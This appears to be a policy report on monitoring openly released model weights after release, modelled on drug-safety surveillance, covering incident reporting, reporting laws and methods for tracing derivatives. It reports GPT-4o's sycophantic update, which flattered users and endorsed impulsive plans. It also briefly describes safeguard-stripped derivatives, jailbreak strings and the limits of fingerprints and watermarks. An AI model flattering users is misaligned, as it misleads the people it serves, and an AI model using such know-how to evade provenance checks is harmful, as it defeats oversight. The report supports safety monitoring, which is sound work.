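# Withdrawal and post-market surveillance for openly released model weights

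## Background on open weights and drug safety monitoring

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose developer has published its weights for anyone to download. The weights are the numerical parameters that determine what the model produces from a given input. Post-market surveillance means monitoring a product's safety after its release, which drug regulators have long done. Some harms of a medicine show up only when far more people take it than took part in its trials, so regulators have built reporting systems, statistical tests and forms of withdrawal. Open-weight models can also cause harms that their developers' tests missed, but by the time these are discovered, the weights are on other people's computers, which the developer cannot monitor or control.

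### What a developer publishes

A language model is a long list of numbers and a short program that does arithmetic with them. Training sets the numbers, which then stay the same until someone changes them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, has 116.8 billion of these numbers. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, it runs on a single processor with 80 GB of memory, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b needs only 16 GB, which a good laptop has. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Beyond Release* that running Meta's larger Llama 3.1 405B on one's own hardware took at least eight data-centre processors, or about $200,000 at early-2025 prices, though users can also rent the machines.

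Most developers who publish a model's weights keep the training data and training code private, which is why the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls most such models "open-weight" rather than "open source". Someone who has the weights can run and alter the model, but usually cannot look up what data it was trained on.

### The release chain

A developer releasing open weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b, first puts them in a repository it controls, often on a hosting platform from which people can download them. Developers tend to use several outlets. For Llama, Solaiman and colleagues list Meta's own website, the platforms Hugging Face and Kaggle, and various partners. The developer can close its repository, and the platform can remove the files or restrict access to them, for example by requiring an account. Both can see only downloads,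 which are a poor measure of use, since one copy may sit untouched on a disk while another serves thousands of people.

Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can upload them somewhere else. OpenAI's licence for gpt-oss, Apache 2.0, permits this. Whoever hosts the new copy can see its traffic and take it down, but OpenAI can do little more than ask the host to remove it. Bengio and colleagues think removing a model from the big platforms is a significant barrier to casual misusers but a much weaker one to motivated people, who can look for a rehosted copy.

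Many users never download the weights. They send requests to an inference provider, a company that runs the model on its own machines and sells access. Microsoft's *OpenAI’s open‑source model*, for instance, announced gpt-oss on the company's Azure cloud service. Much as with a closed model, the provider can monitor requests, limit their rate and block a customer at any time. But on Azure, Microsoft has these powers and OpenAI does not, and each provider sees only its own customers.

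Derivatives are models that other people make from the released weights by fine-tuning them (training them further on new examples), merging them with other models, compressing them or stripping out their safeguards. A derivative can inherit its parent's flaws under a new name and owner. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. The uploader or the platform can remove a derivative from view, but the original developer cannot. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) warns open-weight developers that they will "be unable to shut down or decommission" the systems that others build.

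The last group is private copies, which run on hardware the user controls. Only the holder can see what the model does or turn it off. A bank that hosts its own copy may keep excellent logs, so information about a harm may exist, but only inside the bank. After a release, therefore, nobody can see or stop all of the use, though several parties can each see and stop some of it.

### Two OpenAI models

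Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference this makes with two releases from the same company. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the closed model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people and went along with their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

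According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company watched the model in use for two days. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users had nothing to install because the weights had never left OpenAI's machines. Casper and colleagues say that external evaluation found the problem, whereas OpenAI credits early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, but in both accounts the decisive information arrived after launch.

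Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face when they wrote, and observe that its release "was not reversible". They report no defect that OpenAI tried and failed to fix, but compare what the company could have done if one had appeared. OpenAI likewise concedes in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that if attackers fine-tune the model for harm, the company will have no way to add safeguards or revoke access.

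OpenAI therefore concentrated on precautions before release. It fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and concluded that the resulting model stayed below the level its safety policy labels "High". Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test. The test is a serious precaution, but it targets dangers the developer already has in mind. In April, OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. A fault like that in a downloaded model would persist in every copy whose holder did not replace it.

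Developers can delay the irreversible step of publishing a model's weights. The *Standards Profile* recommends that they first offer the model through closed access, while they can still roll it back, and publish the weights only if no substantial harm has emerged over a sufficient period.

### Why developers release weights all the same

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), borrowing from earlier work, lists five properties that set open weights apart. Two are that the developer cannot rescind access and cannot monitor use. The other three are attractions: broader access, easier customisation, and the ability to adapt and run the model locally.

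The most obvious benefit of open weights is to researchers. The release of DeepSeek's R1, for example, let outsiders do independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Open weights can also help competition. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and open weights let smaller firms and poorer countries build on that spending, for instance by adapting a model to a minority language that large developers would neglect. Organisations with sensitive records can keep them in-house, and OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* mentions this use among its early partners' projects. Letting more people test a model also makes it likelier that someone will find and fix its flaws. Bengio and colleagues accept this argument but caution that nothing guarantees this outcome, and that attackers may use an open model to find weaknesses in similar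 closed ones.

Solaiman and colleagues mention a further benefit that bears on surveillance. Someone who hosts a model locally can keep the same version for as long as they like, whereas a provider can change a remote model without notice. Local users have this stability because a release cannot be reversed. A company that builds a product on gpt-oss-120b knows that nobody else will change its copy of the model, and it may not welcome a mechanism that would let someone do that.

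### Why medicines need watching after approval

A new drug normally goes through three phases of human trials. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), the first usually involves fewer than 100 people, the second up to several hundred, and the third up to about 3,000. Trials of this size are large enough to show whether a drug works and what its common side effects are, but too small to identify rare ones.

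Suppose that a drug causes some reaction in a proportion *p* of the people who take it, and that *n* people take it in a trial. If one patient's reaction has no bearing on another's, the chance that nobody reacts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Now suppose that nobody does. How high could *p* still be? By the usual convention, a value of *p* stays in contention unless it would have made this clean result less than 5% likely. The highest value still in contention therefore solves

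(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

For *n* = 3,000, the upper limit is 0.001. A trial in which none of the 3,000 patients had the reaction is therefore still compatible with a true rate of 1 in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 cases if a million people took the drug. European drug labels class a reaction as "rare" when it affects between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 users, so the trial can't rule out any rate in that range. A reaction that affects 1 in 10,000 patients would fail to appear in a trial of this size about 74% of the time. The manufacturer would need 30,000 patients and no cases to lower the upper limit to 1 in 10,000.

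Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* that the patients in a drug trial often don't resemble the patients who take the drug later. Trials tend to leave out the youngest and oldest patients, people with several illnesses, and people who take other drugs at the same time.

The GPT-4o episode involved a different gap. Before launch, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Sycophancy was not rare, but the company's tests had no good measure of it, so the model might well have passed a larger test of the same kind. Surveillance after release has to catch harms that nobody thought to measure as well as harms too rare to show up in a trial, and the rule of three is a guide only to how many rare harms may remain undetected.

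### From report to action

Pharmacovigilance is the name for detecting, assessing and preventing harms from medicines already in use. Its basic cycle has four steps.

Drug safety monitoring starts when a patient, carer, doctor or manufacturer suspects that a drug has caused harm and reports it to the regulator. The report lists the drug's name, the dose, the batch number, the reaction, and whatever else the patient was taking. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects these reports through a programme called MedWatch, and the European Medicines Agency keeps a database of them called EudraVigilance. A single report is weak evidence that the drug caused the harm, because people fall ill for many reasons while taking medicines.

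Regulators use the term "signal" when reports suggest a possible new link between a drug and a reaction strongly enough to justify an investigation. To assess a signal, investigators ask whether the reaction went away when the patient stopped the drug (a dechallenge), whether it came back when the patient resumed (a rechallenge), and whether another medicine would explain it better. They then grade the link on a scale from "certain" to "unlikely", with further categories for cases they cannot judge. Balendran and colleagues stress that assessment protects good drugs as well as patients, because it can clear a product that reports have wrongly implicated.

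The last step is action, often a new warning on the label. In serious cases, the drug leaves the market. After thalidomide, the FDA gained stronger powers to remove drugs. Monitoring continues either way, and manufacturers file updated safety reports at intervals throughout the drug's life.

Drug safety monitoring relies on patients usually being able to say which drug they took, on batch numbers printed on the packet, and on a supply chain of manufacturers and pharmacies that the regulator can reach. All three may be missing for a derivative of gpt-oss-120b that runs under another name on a private server.

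### The proposal to carry the practice over to AI

By 2023 an "FDA for AI" had become a popular idea. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, counted 43 submissions to a single US government consultation that cited the agency as an inspiration, and complained that such calls rarely went into detail. The institute's study, which drew on the literature and interviews with 20 experts, focused mainly on the FDA's oversight of Class III medical devices, the riskiest category, and less on its oversight of drugs. The study's central proposal is that the most capable models should need regulators' approval before they reach the market.

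The institute borrowed several measures for use after a model's release: incident reporting modeled on MedWatch, powers of investigation and inspection, and rules for suspending or retiring a harmful model. It also adopted the identifier that the FDA requires on every medical device, which lets investigators trace a fault to its source. In the AI version, the identifier goes on computer chips because regulators can track them like other physical goods. This may help regulators find out who is training a large model, but it does not identify weights that someone has copied to a laptop.

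The institute's reporting scheme also works best for models behind an API, the interface through which customers send requests to a provider's machines, because the provider keeps enough control to correct a fault. The institute wanted the law to compel both developers and hosting platforms to restrict or retire harmful open models, but it left the detailed duties of platforms to further research.

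Balendran and colleagues worked more closely from drug safety. The word "algorithmovigilance" is not theirs; they credit it to a 2021 article by Peter Embi about algorithms in healthcare. Their contribution was to go through five practices of pharmacovigilance and propose a counterpart for each:

| Practice in drug safety | Counterpart for AI in healthcare |
|---|---|
| Studies after approval | Tests on data from other hospitals and later periods, and of the effect on clinical work |
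| Case reports | Reports of an "adverse AI-system reaction", with the version, hardware, software and sequence of events |
| Standard vocabularies | Common terms for describing data and models |
| Dechallenge and rechallenge | Attempts to reproduce the error, and removal of components one at a time to find the cause |
| Product labels and leaflets | A document listing known failures by seriousness and frequency, and a public database |

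Balendran and colleagues write throughout about a hospital that uses an identifiable system from an identifiable supplier. They say that their ideas apply beyond healthcare, but they do not consider models that users hold and modify themselves. This omission matters most in their comparison of drugs and AI, where they list as an advantage of AI that a system is easier to update than a medicine. That is true if the supplier has access to the hospital's installation. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version just as quickly but, as Bengio and colleagues note, cannot guarantee that users will adopt it.

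## What a report of harm from an open model must contain

A report of harm from a drug can be very short. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), which took effect in March 2026, sets four minimum criteria: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect product and an adverse event. (ICH is the body through which drug regulators in several regions agree on common rules.) If a company receives a complaint about its medicine that lacks one of these, it can't yet submit the complaint as a case and must make a reasonable effort to find the missing information.

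"Identifiable" means only that a real person exists. The patient's age, sex or initials are enough, and the reporter may stay anonymous. A social media username on its own or a claim that "twenty patients" fell ill isn't enough until someone can connect the reaction to a particular patient. These rules keep out invented cases, help investigators spot duplicates, and give them someone to ask for more detail. Duplicates are common because a patient and a doctor often report the same reaction.

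An adverse event is also defined broadly, as any unwelcome medical occurrence in someone who took the drug, whether or not the drug caused it. If a person volunteers a report, the regulator assumes they suspect a link and leaves the question of cause to later assessment. The reporter must still name the product, which is usually easy for a medicine.

### Translating the four elements

In a report about a model, the person harmed takes the place of the patient. That person may never have used the model, as when someone's face appears in a fabricated sexual image. The victim may also be an organisation, such as a hospital whose files an attacker has encrypted. Some harms have no identifiable victim. If a model's output slightly misleads thousands of people, perhaps none of them could show that it affected them, and a system built on individual cases will miss the harm.

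The reporter needs the least translation. As with drugs, it should be someone with first-hand knowledge of what happened.

In a report about a model, the adverse event is an output together with its consequence, such as advice and the injury to the person who followed it. The report should include the prompt, the output and any standing instructions the model had been given. It also helps to know how often the reporter could reproduce the output, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

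The suspect product is the hardest part of the report to specify. The name "Llama" isn't enough, because it covers many different models. In *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI problems and consulted 49 experts. Developers told them that to fix a fault they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it (a website, an API or another company's product) and the user's location. For an open model, a useful report would also say whether it was a derivative, who made it and from which parent, and whether anyone had compressed it. A reporter who has the file can establish most of this with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if the file changes. Most people who are harmed won't have the file, but fingerprinting methods, which try to recognise a model from its behaviour or its weights, can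 sometimes identify it instead.

### Three cases

Suppose a small charity runs a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss-20b on its own server as a health chatbot. The chatbot tells a user that two medicines are safe to take together. They aren't, and she ends up in hospital. She and her doctor know about the harm and may be able to show the conversation, but she saw only the charity's name for the bot. The charity knows exactly which model it installed, but it may never hear about the hospital visit, and if it does, a report would be evidence against it.

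This reluctance is a common complaint. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), drew on three expert workshops and 87 papers. Workshop participants described a "lack of incentives to report incidents", and some papers noted that logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent. The study collects opinions and doesn't measure how often either problem prevents a report, but both apply to the charity. The case is still recoverable if the doctor asks the charity what it was running. A hobbyist who runs the same model at home would have all four elements and little reason to withhold them, but might not know that there was anywhere to send them.

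In the second case, someone fine-tunes an open image model on photographs of a classmate and makes sexual images of her. She has good reason to report the images but cannot tell which model produced them. The person who made them knows but will not say. Police may find the model on a seized computer, but they are collecting evidence for a prosecution and have little reason to tell the model's developer. If the person who made the images also uploaded the fine-tuned model to a hosting platform, the platform can identify the exact file but does not know about any victim.

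When the images show a child, possessing or submitting them may be illegal, even to prove that a model produced them, as Longpre and colleagues point out. Of the 12 systems they compared, only the AI Incident Database's form came with guidance on this, though Google directs researchers to a separate route for illegal content. A sensible form would tell people not to attach the images and where to report them instead.

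The third case is a piece of malware that sends text to an open model and runs the commands it gets back. The likely reporter is a security analyst who has captured a copy and taken it apart. If the malware calls an inference provider, its requests will normally include the model's name, and the provider may have logs and an account to investigate. If it calls a server that the attacker controls, the name may be false or absent. Analysts have a reason to publish, since their reputations depend on it, but they will probably file the case as malware, and the model's developer may not hear of it. One participant in NIST's workshops was still unsure where to report "model behavior vs traditional security vulnerabilities".

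It is also debatable whether the model in this case is defective, since it wrote working code on request, which is what people want from it. Drug reporting doesn't depend on settling that question. Under the European Medicines Agency's guideline, the ordinary reporting rules cover adverse reactions caused by overdose or deliberate abuse, even though nothing may be wrong with the drug. The same approach seems right for models, because a regulator would want to know that attackers had adopted a particular model whether or not its developer could have prevented it.

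A patient who reacts to a drug usually knows what happened and what she took. In these three cases, different people tend to know what happened and which product was involved, and the one who knows the product often has the most to lose by reporting. A scheme that copied the drug rule and rejected reports without a suspect product would therefore lose most of the abuse-imagery cases. It would do better to accept them with the model marked "unknown" and let someone with access to files or logs try to identify it. These reports couldn't count for or against any particular model, but they would show how much harm nobody had traced to one.

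### Incidents, near misses, flaws and vulnerabilities

AI safety reports cover several kinds of problem, and not all of them need the same four elements. Longpre and colleagues define an incident as a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. Their broader term, flaw, covers any condition or behaviour that allows a violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not it has hurt anyone yet. They define both a vulnerability and a hazard as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. The two terms differ mainly in who uses them, as security specialists say "vulnerability" and safety engineers say "hazard".

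In the charity's case, the chatbot's tendency to misstate a drug interaction is a flaw, and the user's hospital stay is an incident. If a pharmacist had noticed the mistake and refused to hand over the second medicine, that would have been a near miss. If somebody found a string of text that reliably bypassed the chatbot's safeguards, a security specialist would call that a vulnerability.

Some countries require drug companies to report near misses, meaning medication errors that somebody caught in time. For these reports, the guideline doesn't require an identifiable patient but keeps the other three elements. Similarly, a report of a flaw or vulnerability need not involve a victim, but it must identify the exact product and give steps that let somebody else reproduce the problem.

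Open release probably makes flaws easier to report but incidents harder to report. A researcher who finds a flaw in a downloaded model can name the exact file, and anyone else can run the same file and check. With a closed model, the provider may have changed the system by the time a second person tries. But a regulator can't substitute flaw reports for incident reports, because a researcher's demonstration on a test machine doesn't show whether anyone outside the test has been harmed.

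### Where people can report

AI has no single counterpart to MedWatch. There are incident databases, developers' own forms and bodies that coordinate the disclosure of security problems. Longpre and colleagues compared the following channels, among others:

| Channel | Systems covered | What it accepts | Required fields | All fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Any | Incidents, hazards, vulnerabilities | 7 | 19 |
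| OECD reporting framework | Any | Incidents, hazards, vulnerabilities | 7 | 29 |
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Any | Vulnerabilities, hazards | 6 | 13–19 |
| CERT Coordination Center | Any | Vulnerabilities | 13 | 23–29 |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any | Incidents | 15 | 53 |
| OpenAI's content form | OpenAI's | Safety incidents | 6–9 | 12–15 |
| Google's AI bug bounty | Google's | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | 10–12 |

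The AI Incident Database is a public collection of incidents, drawn mainly from news stories. The OECD runs an incident monitor and has drafted a common reporting framework. The framework is not yet a form the public can fill in, but some governments, including the Dutch, use it to share information internally. Participants in NIST's workshops worried that incident monitoring depends too much on press coverage. That dependence would make the malware case more likely to be recorded than the charity's chatbot, because journalists report novel cyberattacks but rarely cover a single bad answer about medicines.

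The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University takes reports of security vulnerabilities and works with the affected vendors, as it has long done for ordinary software. MITRE ATLAS, run by a US non-profit, focuses on attacks against AI systems. None of the 12 systems in the survey belongs to a platform that hosts open weights, which is an awkward omission because these platforms can see a lot about the derivatives they host.

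The most important details for a form to capture about an open model are its version and its parent model. Longpre and colleagues found that most reporting systems collect only the model's name or leave any further detail to a free-text box. A knowledgeable reporter could write "an uncensored merge of two Llama derivatives, compressed to four bits" there, but it would be hard to group that report automatically with others about the same parent. Without a specific prompt, reporters will also often leave these details out.

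FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built in response, improves on some of this. It has six required fields and up to 30 in total, and a reporter can send one submission to several developers, databases and coordinators at once. Hugging Face and other organisations helped develop it. The reports are machine-readable and can record the model's version. Security researchers who tried early prototypes complained that some questions lacked an "unknown" option, and the team addressed this.

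FLARE-AI is limited as a tool for monitoring open models because it doesn't yet handle flaws that spread to derivatives through fine-tuning, a problem its designers leave to future work. It also keeps no central store of reports. This protects reporters, who control where their reports go, but whichever databases received copies would have to count cases across models. Its designers also haven't yet measured whether it increases the number of reports or speeds up repairs.

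### How much goes unreported

Even with good forms, most harms from medicines never reach a regulator. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that used more intensive methods to find reactions than waiting for reports. It compared the reactions found by these methods with those that reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

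That range makes it hard to estimate the true number of cases from reports. If 94% of reactions go unreported, each report represents about 17 reactions. At 82% it represents between five and six, and at 98% it represents 50. A regulator who receives 100 reports therefore can't multiply by a standard factor, because the true number could plausibly be anywhere from under 600 to 5,000.

People report the worst reactions somewhat more often than others, but still not reliably. Across 19 studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs, Hazell and Shakir found a median of 85% unreported. The review *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin comes away in sheets. Canada had 674 episodes in six years, and only 4% reached the national monitoring programme, even though the patients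 were in hospitals with staff trained to recognise the problem.

The reasons for under-reporting are largely mundane. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023) write in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* that their earlier review found a strong relationship between under-reporting and what health professionals knew and thought about the system. Training and simpler forms can plausibly reduce under-reporting. They could also help with accidental harms from open models, such as those from the charity's chatbot, where the people involved might report if they knew how.

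Deliberate misuse is different because the person who knows the most about it is trying to hide it. Doctors who don't report a rash are busy or unsure, but a man making abuse images has a reason to hide both the images and the model, and no campaign for better reporting will persuade him. The victim may not know that the images exist. Nobody has an under-reporting rate for open models comparable to the 94% for drug reactions, and a rate for misuse would be hard to get because a study would need an independent way to find the cases that perpetrators hid. A low count of reported misuse is therefore very weak evidence that a model is rarely misused.

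Making reports compulsory does not ensure that they are filed or that they are informative. American law requires manufacturers and hospitals to report certain failures of medical devices to the FDA, but puts no such duty on individual clinicians or patients. *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (Price, 2026) describes a study by Boris Babic and colleagues of reports on devices that use AI, covering 2010 to 2023. Five devices accounted for 98% of the reports. Most of the descriptions merely noted a "malfunction", and much of the other information was missing. A few manufacturers probably reported diligently and the rest hardly at all, although five devices could conceivably have caused nearly all the trouble. Reporting was this poor even though the devices had known makers and buyers.

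### Who has a duty to report

Three recent laws require developers of powerful models to report incidents. Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Companies that supply these models must report serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health, to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. They can sign the AI Office's voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025) to help show that they comply. Signatories promise in Commitment 9 to track, document and report serious incidents throughout a model's life, along with possible corrective measures.

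Publishing the weights doesn't remove this duty. The Act's exemption for open-source models covers certain documentation requirements and does not extend to models with systemic risk. Article 55 doesn't apply to any model below the systemic-risk threshold, open or closed. The image model in the second case could easily fall below that threshold, since a model doesn't have to be large to produce abusive pictures.

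Someone who modifies a model can become the provider of the modified version under the Act, so some derivatives could in principle have their own responsible party. This could work for a company that adapts a model and sells it under its own name, but an anonymous uploader who has removed a model's safeguards is unlikely to report to the AI Office.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Critical incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single event. They also include unauthorised access to or modification of a model's weights that leads to death or injury. That category hardly fits open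 weights, because a licence such as Apache 2.0 authorises everyone to obtain and modify them. None of the three cases above would normally qualify.

SB 53 also requires the Office of Emergency Services to let members of the public report incidents. A report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. It does not have to include the model's name or version, though a reporter could put them in the description.

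From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require companies that develop large frontier models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. For an open-weight developer, the deadline matters less than whether it learns of the incident at all. Outside any service it runs itself, it depends on the news, researchers and whatever users and inference providers choose to tell it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges this problem, and its account carries some weight because Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, co-wrote it.

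The deadline for drug companies also starts when they learn of a case. Once anyone on their staff, or working on their behalf, has the four elements, they have 15 days to report a reaction that is both serious and missing from the drug's label. They also have to record the reports they receive, follow up incomplete cases and handle reports from the scientific literature or their own websites. Without duties like these, a developer whose deadline starts only when it learns of a harm has a reason not to look. The Code's separate commitment to monitor models after release could counter this for the companies that sign it.

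The law could also put duties on parties that know more than the developer, such as the inference provider in the malware case, the platform that hosts the image derivative and the charity with the chatbot. Longpre and colleagues point to Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to report incidents. A company that builds such a system on an open model would at least know which model it had used. Extending reporting duties to large inference providers and hosting platforms would cover more of the remaining cases, but their customers would lose some privacy, and the duties would still not cover someone running a private copy.

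## Tracing a harm to a particular set of weights

An investigator with a report of harm has to find out which model produced the output and whether the output caused the harm. A clear-cut injury doesn't show which file of weights a chatbot was running on, and an investigator who identifies the file still has to establish whether the chatbot's advice hurt anyone.

### Batch numbers and shared names

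The closest medical parallel to a family of derivatives is a biological medicine, such as a hormone or antibody that living cells produce. Several companies may sell versions under one nonproprietary name, the international scientific name of the active substance. *EU pharmacovigilance regulatory requirements of anticancer biosimilar monoclonal antibodies* warns that biologicals with the same name are not necessarily the same product.

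*Biosimilars 101* describes a harm that was hard to trace to one product. Between 1998 and 2004, a growing number of European patients on epoetin, an anaemia drug, stopped making red blood cells. Investigators eventually blamed a manufacturing change in one brand, Eprex. Finding the right drug was slow and difficult even though only three of that type were on the market. There are now many more, and one company's copy of epoetin alfa sells under three brand names.

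European rules now require reports about biologicals to identify the brand and batch number, according to *Synthetic polypeptides using a biologic as a reference medicinal product*. However, *Traceability of biologics in the Netherlands* examined 1,523 reports and found a traceable brand name in 76% of them but a batch number in only 5%, probably because hospitals rarely record it. The batch number is also hard to recover later. At a hospital described in *Initial Results of a Prospective Study and Identification of New Strategies*, nurses threw the packaging away soon after giving a plasma product, and staff could recover the batch number only within the first hours and failed to do so in three of four adverse events.

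The lesson for AI is to automatically record which model produced each reply, since people won't reliably work this out afterwards. A server could log a code identifying the exact weights file beside each reply with almost no overhead.

### Names, versions and hashes

A model's name works much like a drug's nonproprietary name. A version number makes it more specific, but whoever uploads a derivative chooses both, and may omit the parent model and its licence terms. Ogawa (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, notes that the provenance of derivatives rests on unverifiable self-reports. Renaming also scatters reports of one flaw across many apparent products, which weakens any statistics based on those reports.

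A cryptographic hash identifies a file regardless of its name. A function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. The same file gives the same hash on every computer, and two different files practically never share one. If a file on a charity's server has the same hash as a file in OpenAI's repository, the two are identical. Anyone who still has the file can recompute its hash, so the hash can't be lost the way a batch number is when packaging is thrown away.

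The same design makes hashes poor at identifying derivatives. Changing a single bit of the file flips about half the bits of the hash, so the hashes of two nearly identical files look no more alike than those of two unrelated ones. Fine-tuning alters the weights and compression rounds them, so both change the hash, as does saving the same numbers in a different file format. A match is therefore close to conclusive, but a mismatch shows only that this isn't the exact file, and most derivatives will produce one.

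### Inferring parentage from the weights

If an investigator has both the suspect file and a possible parent, a statistical test can show whether they are related when a hash can't. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, rely on the fact that the units inside a network's layers have no natural order. Training starts from random numbers, so in two models trained separately, unit 17 of one has no more in common with unit 17 of the other than with unit 300. A fine-tuned model keeps its parent's order, so its unit 17 still resembles the parent's unit 17.

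The test pairs each unit in one model with its closest match in the other and measures how well their positions agree. If the models are independent, the pairing is a random shuffle, so one can calculate an exact p-value, which is the probability that chance would produce a given level of agreement.

Zhu and colleagues applied this to all 210 pairs among 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. The test still worked on Llemma, whose makers started from Llama 2 and trained it on another 750 billion tokens (word fragments). It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a model that leaked from the French company Mistral, descends from Llama 2. The p-values are exact only if the two models have the same architecture and nobody has disguised one of them. A variant that doesn't require those conditions can also show which layers of a larger model went into a smaller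 one, but its p-values are approximate.

In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) compute a score that is close to 1 if two models are related and close to 0 if they are not. They multiply the matrices within each block of each network, subtract a pattern that all trained models of this type share, and compare what is left. In small models of about 30 million weights, compressed copies scored 0.999 and fine-tuned copies 0.980. The lowest score for any derived model was 0.855, for one with 70% of its weights deleted, and no unrelated model scored above 0.004.

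In tests on public models, Llama 2's chat version scored 0.995 against the base model. CodeLlama, which Meta had trained much further on code, scored only 0.336, while seven unrelated models of the same shape all scored below 0.001. These scores separate the related models from the unrelated ones perfectly, but the formal guarantee is weaker. The method sets its threshold at the highest score among unrelated models, so with only seven of them, the chance of a false match could be as high as 1 in 8. More comparison models would lower that limit, but few architectures have many independently trained examples.

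The score is the same in both directions, so it can't show which model came first. It also measures shared weights rather than shared behaviour. A model trained from scratch to imitate another's answers scored about 0.002 against its teacher. Such a copy might well have learned dangerous behaviour from the teacher, so a low score doesn't rule out the teacher as the source of the harm.

Both methods work on a file from a seized computer or a hosting platform, and they are practical for checking one suspect model against a shortlist. Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping all of Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons. Tracing models merged from several parents remains largely unsolved.

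### Inferring parentage from the answers

Often the investigator can only send the suspect model questions. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a test for this situation. They send the same *T* prompts to the suspect and to a candidate parent, and calculate how often the first token of the two replies is the same:

μ = (number of prompts with matching first tokens) / *T*.

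Unrelated models sometimes agree too, so the researchers repeat the calculation with a set of control models. They name the candidate as the parent only if its μ is significantly higher than every control's. If the suspect answers with some randomness, they can ask each question several times and take the most frequent reply.

In a trial on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, none above 4 billion weights, 90% to 95% of the matches the test reported were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the true derivatives. Nikolić and colleagues give two independent medical models as an example of a likely false match, because their shared subject makes their answers more similar, which complicates investigations of health chatbots. Heavy retraining can hide a real relationship.

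Ogawa's method uses the probabilities that each model assigns to given pieces of text, which requires more access than reading the model's answers but doesn't require the weights. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the training text, and later descendants inherit the increase, so the method can infer which models descend from which. Ogawa tested it on 25 family trees built from three base models. Most public chatbots don't reveal these probabilities, so the operator would have to cooperate.

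### Marks that developers plant

A developer can make a model easier to identify by putting a mark in it before release. One kind of mark, a fingerprint, is a fixed reply to a secret prompt, called a key. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) trained models to give such replies to random-looking keys. To check for a fingerprint, an investigator must be able to query the suspected model and must know the key, which normally has to come from the developer.

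Fingerprints seem to last fairly well. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), they still worked after quantization, which compresses a model by storing its weights less precisely, and most of the models kept them through fine-tuning on general instructions or medical conversations. Fingerprints survive merging less predictably. *FPEdit* (2025) compared several methods and reported UTF as an exception because its fingerprint still worked at every mixing ratio. A fingerprint can show that a chatbot descends from a particular release, but not which derivative is running, because all the derivatives inherit the same reply.

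A watermark is a statistical pattern in the model's output. In a common version, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens at each step, and the model slightly favours green. If a fraction γ of the vocabulary is green, an ordinary text of *n* tokens should contain about γ*n* green ones. A detector that counts *G* of them calculates

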